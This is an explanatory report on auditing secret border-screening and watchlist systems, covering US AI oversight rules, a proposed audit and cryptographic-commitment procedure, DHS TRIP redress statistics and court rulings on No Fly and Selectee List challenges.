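In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets the rules for high-impact AI. It requires testing, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and an appeal process, and it gave agencies a year to comply. It does not cover national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

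The main weakness is that the agency's own officials classify the system, arrange the tests and grant the waivers. The impact assessment needs a reviewer who did not work on the system, but the reviewer can come from the same agency. In July 2026, CBP removed one traveller tool from the high-impact category without justification, which shows how easily an agency can remove a duty.

### A workable audit procedure

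These laws give auditors access and some records, but no method for measuring a secret system's errors. The following procedure would measure them, though no border agency seems to have tried all of it.

1. The auditor and the agency settle the definitions described earlier, such as the target condition, before anyone looks at the results. They also fix the sample size and the lowest acceptable result. Suppose they set a minimum sensitivity of 15 per cent, and the estimate is 20 per cent with a confidence interval from 12 to 35. The auditor must then report that the test did not settle whether the system met the minimum, however much the agency likes the figure of 20.

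2. The agency freezes a copy of every version of the system, including the cutoff and the watchlist as it stood at the time. It must remain free to change a rule overnight if it learns of a plot, but the change creates a new version with its own results. Otherwise six months of weekly updates would produce an average over 26 different systems, none of which might still be in use.

3. The agency logs every traveller, including those whom nothing flagged. The log shows which version processed the booking, what it produced, what the human reviewer decided and why, and what any search found. Officers who pick passengers by hand must record their reasons as well.

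4. A statistician with a security clearance, employed by the overseer, does the analysis on the agency's premises. An authority other than the audited agency should issue the clearance, or the agency could delay an unwelcome auditor indefinitely.

5. The agency gets a fixed period to object to passages in the draft report. It must state the harm that each passage would cause, and a judge or another independent person settles disputes. The published version states whether the missing passages would change any conclusion.

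Step 3 is difficult in the EU because estimating misses requires data on passengers who raised no suspicion, and authorities may generally keep that data for only six months, according to the CJEU's press release on its ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The auditor therefore has to draw the random sample, arrange the checks and calculate the results within that time. For these passengers, the auditor cannot use outcomes that take years, such as convictions, unless the law allows the auditor to keep a small protected sample.

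NSIRA advised that a separate unit should collect and analyse demographic data, such as ethnicity, so that targeting officers never see it while choosing passengers.

### Proving which rule was in use

A cleared auditor still has to trust that the rule the agency shows them is the one it used to screen passengers. The agency could write a more defensible rule for the audit, and nobody outside it would know. A cryptographic commitment makes such a swap detectable.

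It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string. Changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and there is no known practical way to find two files with the same string. The procedure works like this:

1. Before a rule goes live, the agency puts the rule and a long random number into one file, calculates the string and publishes it.
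2. Months later, the auditor receives the file in a secure room and calculates the string again.
3. If the two strings match, this is the file to which the agency committed on the earlier date. If they differ, somebody has changed it.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the rule. Suppose a rule combines one of 200 departure countries with one of 10 ways of paying, 30 booking periods, 20 lengths of stay and 50 types of baggage. That makes 60 million possible rules. Without the random number, an outsider with an ordinary laptop could calculate the string for each rule in minutes and find the one that matched. With a 256-bit random number in the file, the outsider would have to guess that number too, and it has too many possible values to try.

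A matching string proves that the rule existed on the earlier date, but not that it ever ran. To check that it ran, the auditor applies the committed rule to the logged bookings and compares the flags with those in the log. A small sample would probably miss a substituted rule. If the real rule and the substitute each flag one passenger in 10,000, they disagree on at most two in 10,000, so 300 randomly chosen bookings would expose the difference at most about 6 per cent of the time. A computer can apply a fixed rule to millions of bookings quickly, so the auditor should check every logged booking.

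An agency could still cheat in other ways. It could alter the log, so it should also publish a string for each day's log. It could leave out some bookings, which the auditor can detect by comparing the log with the airlines' count of the records they sent. It could also commit to ten rules and later produce only the most flattering one, so each commitment needs a start date and an end date, and the auditor must account for every commitment.

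None of this shows whether the rule is any good, and it cannot reveal passengers whom officers flagged outside the system, such as those Canadian officers picked from a list.

### What secrecy protects

Agencies have good reasons to hide the content of a targeting rule. If a courier learned that officers look for one-way tickets bought two days before departure, he could cheaply buy a return ticket a week earlier. The names on a watchlist, the informants behind them and material from foreign governments deserve protection too. Secrecy about rules is never complete, since a gang can send people with empty suitcases and see who gets stopped. But sending them costs more than reading the rule in a report.

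A smuggler who reads that a system flagged 5,000 passengers across the whole country last year does not learn what to change about his booking. More detailed figures can be revealing. If an agency publishes the number of flags for an airport, and then the number for the same airport without one route, anyone can subtract one from the other to find the number for that route.

Error rates fall between what can safely be published and what should stay secret, because a low detection rate might encourage smugglers. Publishing ranges is a reasonable compromise. An estimated sensitivity of 20 per cent, with a confidence interval from 12 to 35, could appear as "between 10 and 40 per cent". The public would learn that the system probably misses most violations, while a smuggler would not learn much about his chances on a particular flight. The auditor should fix the ranges in advance and use the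 same ones in every report. If one report puts a figure between 10 and 40 per cent and another puts the same figure between 35 and 60, readers can work out that it lies between 35 and 40.

Agencies can also exaggerate the danger of disclosure. In 2001, GAO published the estimated share of serious violations caught at US airports and land crossings, but CBP later treated the same kind of figure as too sensitive to publish. An agency that wants to withhold such a figure should have to explain what harm the earlier publication did.

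Germany publishes the number of active patterns and the number of pattern matches without disclosing what any pattern looks for. Canada probably doesn't need to conceal the number of its scenarios either.

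## Correcting errors for the traveller

An audit can show that one watchlist entry in ten is faulty, but this doesn't help the people listed in those entries until someone corrects each one. Travellers can request corrections themselves, though usually without knowing which record caused the problem.

### How DHS TRIP works

In the United States they apply to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which TSA runs. Typical applicants could not print a boarding pass, keep going to secondary inspection or lost their Global Entry membership. The process has four steps:

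1. The traveller files an inquiry through an online portal.
2. Staff work out whether the watchlist had anything to do with it. Usually it did not.
3. If it may have, the Threat Screening Center checks whether the traveller is the person in an entry. If so, it consults the other agencies involved and keeps, changes or removes the entry.
4. DHS TRIP sends a letter, normally without confirming or denying that the traveller is on a list. It may include a redress control number, a seven-digit code to enter when booking flights.

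CBP and TSA correct a mistaken identity in different ways, according to GAO. When the center tells CBP about a traveller it has confused with someone on the list, CBP creates an override record, even if she has not complained, so that she does not go to secondary inspection for the same reason again. TSA adds her to its Cleared List after hearing from DHS TRIP, but this works reliably only if she enters her redress number correctly every time she books. An auditor can measure how much the correction depends on her entering the number correctly by running the same booking through a copy of the system with the correct number, with no number and with one digit wrong.

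Neither correction helps someone who really is the person in a bad entry, or someone whom a rule or score flagged.

Members of Congress and the agencies' complaint centres refer travellers to DHS TRIP, and freedom of information requests seldom reveal anyone's status.

### What 289 inquiries show about error

US persons sent DHS TRIP roughly 20,000 inquiries between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. GAO found that 289 of them came from people who were on the watchlist or whom an agency had mistaken for someone on it.

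| Outcome | Inquiries | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Misidentified, never on the watchlist | 21 | 7% |
| Downgraded, for example from the No Fly List to the Expanded Selectee List | 9 | 3% |

Without the 21 misidentified people, 268 inquiries remain, and 33 per cent of those ended in removal. Just Security reports matching figures from the oversight board, but these probably come from the same DHS data and so are not independent confirmation.

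A third is a lot for entries that the center reviews twice a year, but it is not the error rate of the list, because most of the nearly 6,000 US persons on it did not complain. The 88 removals would put the error rate at about 1.5 per cent if all the other entries were sound, but about 2,000 entries would have to be removed if the others were as weak as those of the people who complained. The people who complained may not be typical. Those with weak entries may be more puzzled by their treatment and so more likely to write in. A real plotter has good reason not to draw attention to his travel, and someone who never flies may not notice being on the list.

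Officials at the Threat Screening Center told GAO that an entry can be correct at first and lose its basis later, so removal also does not necessarily mean that the original listing was wrong. The 171 unchanged cases do not prove that those entries were right, because the reviewers applied the same low standard to largely the same file and most applicants did not know what they had to rebut.

The oversight board also reports that in 2022, nine of 370 people who believed they were on the list were actually on it. Travellers who aren't told why officers stop them are evidently bad at guessing the reason. The other 361 may still have had good grounds for complaint, since an entry for someone with the same name, a targeting rule or a score could have caused their trouble.

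The 21 misidentifications seem very few given the board's finding that 40 per cent of the encounters referred to the center involved the wrong person. Most misidentified travellers probably never apply, because an officer clears them on the spot or an override record prevents a repeat.

### How courts forced the government to give reasons

In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form the opposite way from its instructions, which mistakenly put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She applied for redress, but the reply did not reveal whether she had ever been on a list. The agent learned of his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ordered the government to clear the mistaken designation from all its records. He compared such information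 to a bad credit report, because it spreads from one database to the next.

A reviewer who looked only at the database would have seen an ordinary listing. To find the error, someone had to check the original form and talk to the person who filled it in.

Five months later, in *Latif v. Holder*, a federal judge in Oregon ruled for 13 US citizens and permanent residents who could not fly. The government had neither confirmed that they were on the No Fly List nor given reasons. The judge held that this denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to correct a mistake.

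The government revised its procedures in 2015. Pillard (2026), in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, describes the stages that now apply to US persons on the No Fly List:

1. TSA tells the traveller that he is on the list and offers more information.
2. If he asks for it, TSA and the center prepare an unclassified summary of the evidence and invite a response.
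3. The center reviews the response. It can take him off the No Fly List or recommend keeping him on it, in which case the head of TSA makes the final decision.

GAO counted only nine US persons who got as far as asking for reasons in the same 22 months. By the end of that period, one had been moved to a less restrictive list and the other eight cases were still open. One person appealed to the head of TSA, who left that person on the list.

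In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, accepted the new procedures for the *Latif* plaintiffs still on the list, but it did not decide whether the procedures would be adequate in another case (Fisher, 2019).

Khalid's case shows how little a summary can contain. He is a US citizen who could not board a flight from Pakistan in 2019. In January 2022 TSA told him that the government had concerns about his "association with a known terrorist organization" and about his candour in an FBI interview in 2012, when he was a minor. The passage that Pillard quotes does not name the organisation. Khalid replied that he had been truthful and had no links to foreign terrorists. The accusation was too vague for anyone to say much more. TSA kept him on the list in June 2022, and the court upheld that decision on 14 April 2026, about seven years after the missed flight.

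The opinion also mentions a man called Tarhuni, who received a more specific reason. The government was concerned about the nature and purpose of his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He described in detail what he had done there, and the government removed him from the list, partly because of what he had submitted. This is only one case, but a traveller can answer a question about a trip more easily than one about an unnamed group.

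An auditor should not count a ruling like Khalid's as a confirmed true flag, because the judges did not decide for themselves whether he was dangerous. They read the secret evidence without him or his lawyer and, in a review they described as "highly deferential", asked only whether a reasonable person could accept it as supporting TSA's decision.

### Removal without an answer

The government can also take someone off the list during a lawsuit and then ask the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning nothing is left to decide. The traveller can fly again but never learns whether the listing was a mistake.

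The Supreme Court's decision in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) made it harder for the government to end a lawsuit over the No Fly List by taking the plaintiff off it. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, alleged that FBI agents had offered to help get him off the list if he would inform on members of his mosque. He refused, and the government removed him in 2016, while his suit was under way. It later declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The justices ruled unanimously that this was not enough to end the case, because the government might list him again if he did the same things in future. They did not decide whether he had belonged on the list.

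Later rulings have been mixed. Bloomberg Law's *No Fly List Removal of Yemeni American Moots D.C. Circuit Appeal* (2025) reports that in April 2025 an appeals court dismissed the case of Fahmi Moharam, a US-Yemeni citizen, after the government stated that he was off the No Fly List and would not return to it. In *Long v. Bondi*, the Fourth Circuit (2025) applied *Fikre* and revived a truck driver's claims. It accepted that he could challenge his place on the wider watchlist because TSA had refused him credentials he needed for work.

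When the government removes an entry during litigation, an auditor cannot tell from the removal alone whether the entry was wrong or out of date, or whether the government did not want to defend it.

### Suing over the wider watchlist

People on the Selectee List do not get the extra stages. Halil Demir, who runs an international aid organisation, has gone through extended airport screening since 2016, although the government has cleared him to attend some official events. He filed five DHS TRIP inquiries and got only a brief standard letter that neither confirmed nor denied anything. He says he found his name in a copy of the Selectee List that a hacker had taken from an airline.

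In 2026 an appeals court in Chicago split his case in two, according to FindLaw's *Halil Demir v. Markwayne Mullin*. His challenge to the listing belongs in a district court, the lowest federal court, because the center controls the Selectee List. His complaint that DHS TRIP gives him no real chance to correct errors has to start in an appeals court, because TSA created the programme. That complaint may not succeed, since the D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected a similar challenge from a traveller named Abdellatif, who had also received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied anything.

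No court can order the center to remove Khalid from the watchlist while the No Fly decision against him stands. The D.C. Circuit (2026) explained in a separate ruling, *Khalid v. Blanche*, that challenges to the No Fly List go to an appeals court and challenges to the wider watchlist go to a district court. But the No Fly List is part of the watchlist. Tampa Free Press' *Court Bars Watchlist Challenge While No Fly Status Stands* reports the majority's conclusion that a district court cannot take him off the watchlist, because that would overturn the No Fly decision. The appeals court that upheld the No Fly decision had no power over the center. Pillard, who had written the ruling against him on the No Fly List, dissented and called the result a "legal limbo".

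### Whether to tell people that they are on the list

In the oversight board's January 2025 report, the majority favoured telling US persons who face repeated screening whether they are on the watchlist. Beth Williams, who dissented, is now the board's only member, so the board is unlikely to press the idea.

The argument for notice is that nobody can correct a record without knowing it exists, and Demir has spent years trying to do so. The government also already confirms No Fly status to US persons, even though it considers the people on that list the most dangerous.

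The government's general case for secrecy is that a suspect who learns he is listed may change his behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. One reply is that a traveller whom officers search on every flight must already have worked out that she is listed, but that depends on how many unlisted travellers they also search every time.

Suppose that TSA searches every listed person on every flight and a random 1 per cent of everyone else. About one US resident in 55,000 is a US person on the list. After three searches in a row, the odds that a resident is listed are 100³ ÷ 55,000, or about 18 to 1, so she can be about 95 per cent sure and secrecy would protect very little. But if TSA also searches one person in 10,000 every time for some other reason, such as sharing a name with a listed person, the chance that she is listed is only about 15 per cent even after 20 searches in a row. The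 board's figure of nine people in 370 suggests that reality is closer to this second case, in which official confirmation would tell a plotter something he did not know.

Exceptions can reveal information too. If the government told everyone whether they were on the list except people under active investigation, anyone refused an answer could infer that they were being investigated. If it told only people on the list, a terrorist group could have several members apply and send whoever got no notice.

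The government has had to accept these difficulties for the No Fly List since 2015. An auditor with the right clearance could check whether any of the disclosures made since then damaged an investigation. If none did, the case for keeping people like Demir uninformed would be much weaker.

### Letting someone else see the evidence

Governments can also show the evidence to someone who is not allowed to pass it on. The United States, Britain, the EU and Canada have tried several versions of this.

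| Arrangement | Who sees the secret evidence | What the traveller learns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-cleared counsel | The traveller's own lawyer, if the government grants a clearance and access | Whatever the lawyer may repeat | The court or agency hearing the case |
| Special advocate | A cleared lawyer whom the state appoints to represent the traveller's interests | Usually a summary | A judge |
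| Indirect access under EU law | A data protection authority | Sometimes only that the authority has made its checks | The authority, with a right to go to court |
| Canadian no-fly appeal | A Federal Court judge, who can appoint a cleared lawyer to help | A summary | The judge |

Cleared counsel can keep talking to the client, which is a great advantage if the case depends on the purpose of a phone call or a journey. The government may worry that the lawyer's questions will reveal what is in the file. The special advocate system, which Britain has used since the 1990s and Canada uses in some immigration cases, addresses that worry by cutting off most contact once the advocate has read the secret material. After that, she usually needs permission to speak to the person about the case.

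Khalid suspected that the evidence against him came from his estranged mother, but nobody on his side read the file. A special advocate could have read it after hearing his suspicion. If he was right, the advocate could have pointed out to the judges that the source might have a grudge, and otherwise could have looked for other weaknesses.

Indirect access is cheaper for the traveller because she does not need a lawyer. It has often ended with a letter stating that the authority has done its checks, which gives her no more information than a DHS TRIP letter. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Belgium's police data supervisor, that people can challenge such an outcome in court.

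Canada has the clearest timetable. Someone who cannot board because of the no-fly list has 60 days to ask the public safety minister for removal. The minister has 120 days to decide, with one possible extension of the same length. Under a change parliament passed in 2019, the name comes off the list if the minister misses the deadline. Previously, a missed deadline counted as a refusal. After a refusal, the traveller can appeal to the Federal Court, where the judge may rely on evidence left out of the summary given to the traveller. Appeals do not catch every error, since Canada's own reviewers later found people on the list without proper justification.

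### Redress for a score

All these procedures assume there is an entry to remove. A risk score comes from many inputs, and no single input is the reason for it. The score may be 40 on one trip and 95 on the next, and it may have changed again by the time a traveller complains.

Published redress figures provide no information about such cases. About 19,700 of the inquiries GAO counted had no connection with the watchlist. GAO gives random selection as an example of the cause, but this group would also include anyone a rule or score had flagged.

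A reviewer could rescore the traveller's past trips using the version of the model in use at the time. Suppose a woman made ten trips and the score sent her to secondary inspection on six of them. The reviewer finds that a record of a cash seizure in her file belongs to someone else. Without that record, the model would have flagged her on only one trip. The agency can delete the record and tell her that it has corrected an error that contributed to her searches, without explaining how the model works.

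If the model still flags her six times after the correction, the agency should delete the record anyway, but this will not help her. Her data are accurate, but her route or way of paying resembles what the model has learned to associate with smuggling, so her complaint is really about the model. One case cannot show whether the model flags people like her too often, but the reviewer can pass it to the auditor, who can check how often such travellers turn out to be carrying anything.

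An exemption like CBP's override record makes sense for a traveller mistaken for someone else, because she will never become that person. But if a smuggling score flagged her, smugglers could exploit a permanent exemption by paying her to carry a bag. A better remedy is to make sure that the score takes account of her clean inspections, and to require a supervisor's approval for further searches on the same grounds for, say, a year. Random checks could still select her.

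Correcting an error depends on the agency keeping the inputs, the score and the model version for each trip. EU rules let agencies keep data about unsuspected passengers for only six months, so a traveller who waits a year to complain may find that nobody can rerun the score.

### Minimum features of a redress system

Any such system needs a deadline. US agencies had no overall time limit for watchlist inquiries when GAO examined them, and GAO recommended setting one. The seven agencies accepted all 24 of its recommendations on nominations and redress, but had carried out only one by August 2025. They can move faster, though. If someone who has applied for redress also sues, the center gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any updates that might affect the person's status. There must also be a consequence for missing the deadline. Canada's automatic removal is the strongest consequence,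 but a government that thinks this too risky for people it considers capable of an attack could send late cases straight to a judge.

Whoever decides a traveller's complaint should be independent and able to read the whole file. For the Selectee List, the center that accepted the nomination also decides the complaint. For the No Fly List, the head of TSA decides, but Pillard notes that in Khalid's case the reasoning "closely tracked" the center's recommendation. The reviewer should decide afresh whether the evidence meets the standard, rather than whether the earlier decision was reasonable. The reviewer should also be able to question the official who made the nomination, as Ibrahim's lawyers eventually did.

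A correction has to reach every system that received the error, including those of foreign governments. The agency should keep a list of recipients and have each one confirm the change. It can then run the traveller's details through each of its own systems to see whether the old record still produces a match. These checks are worthwhile because removals can fail to reach some systems, just as the Justice Department's auditors found in 2007 that listings were missing from some systems.

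Finally, the auditor should receive the outcome of each case and its cause. For a removal, this means whether the entry never met the standard, stopped meeting it or described the wrong person, and how long the correction took. Refusals need checking too. If an independent reviewer reopened a random 60 of the 171 unchanged cases and found every entry justified, the share of wrong refusals would probably be below 5 per cent. The causes of removals can also help the auditor find errors that nobody has complained about. If 30 of the 88 removals came from one field office, for example, the auditor should check that office's other nominations.
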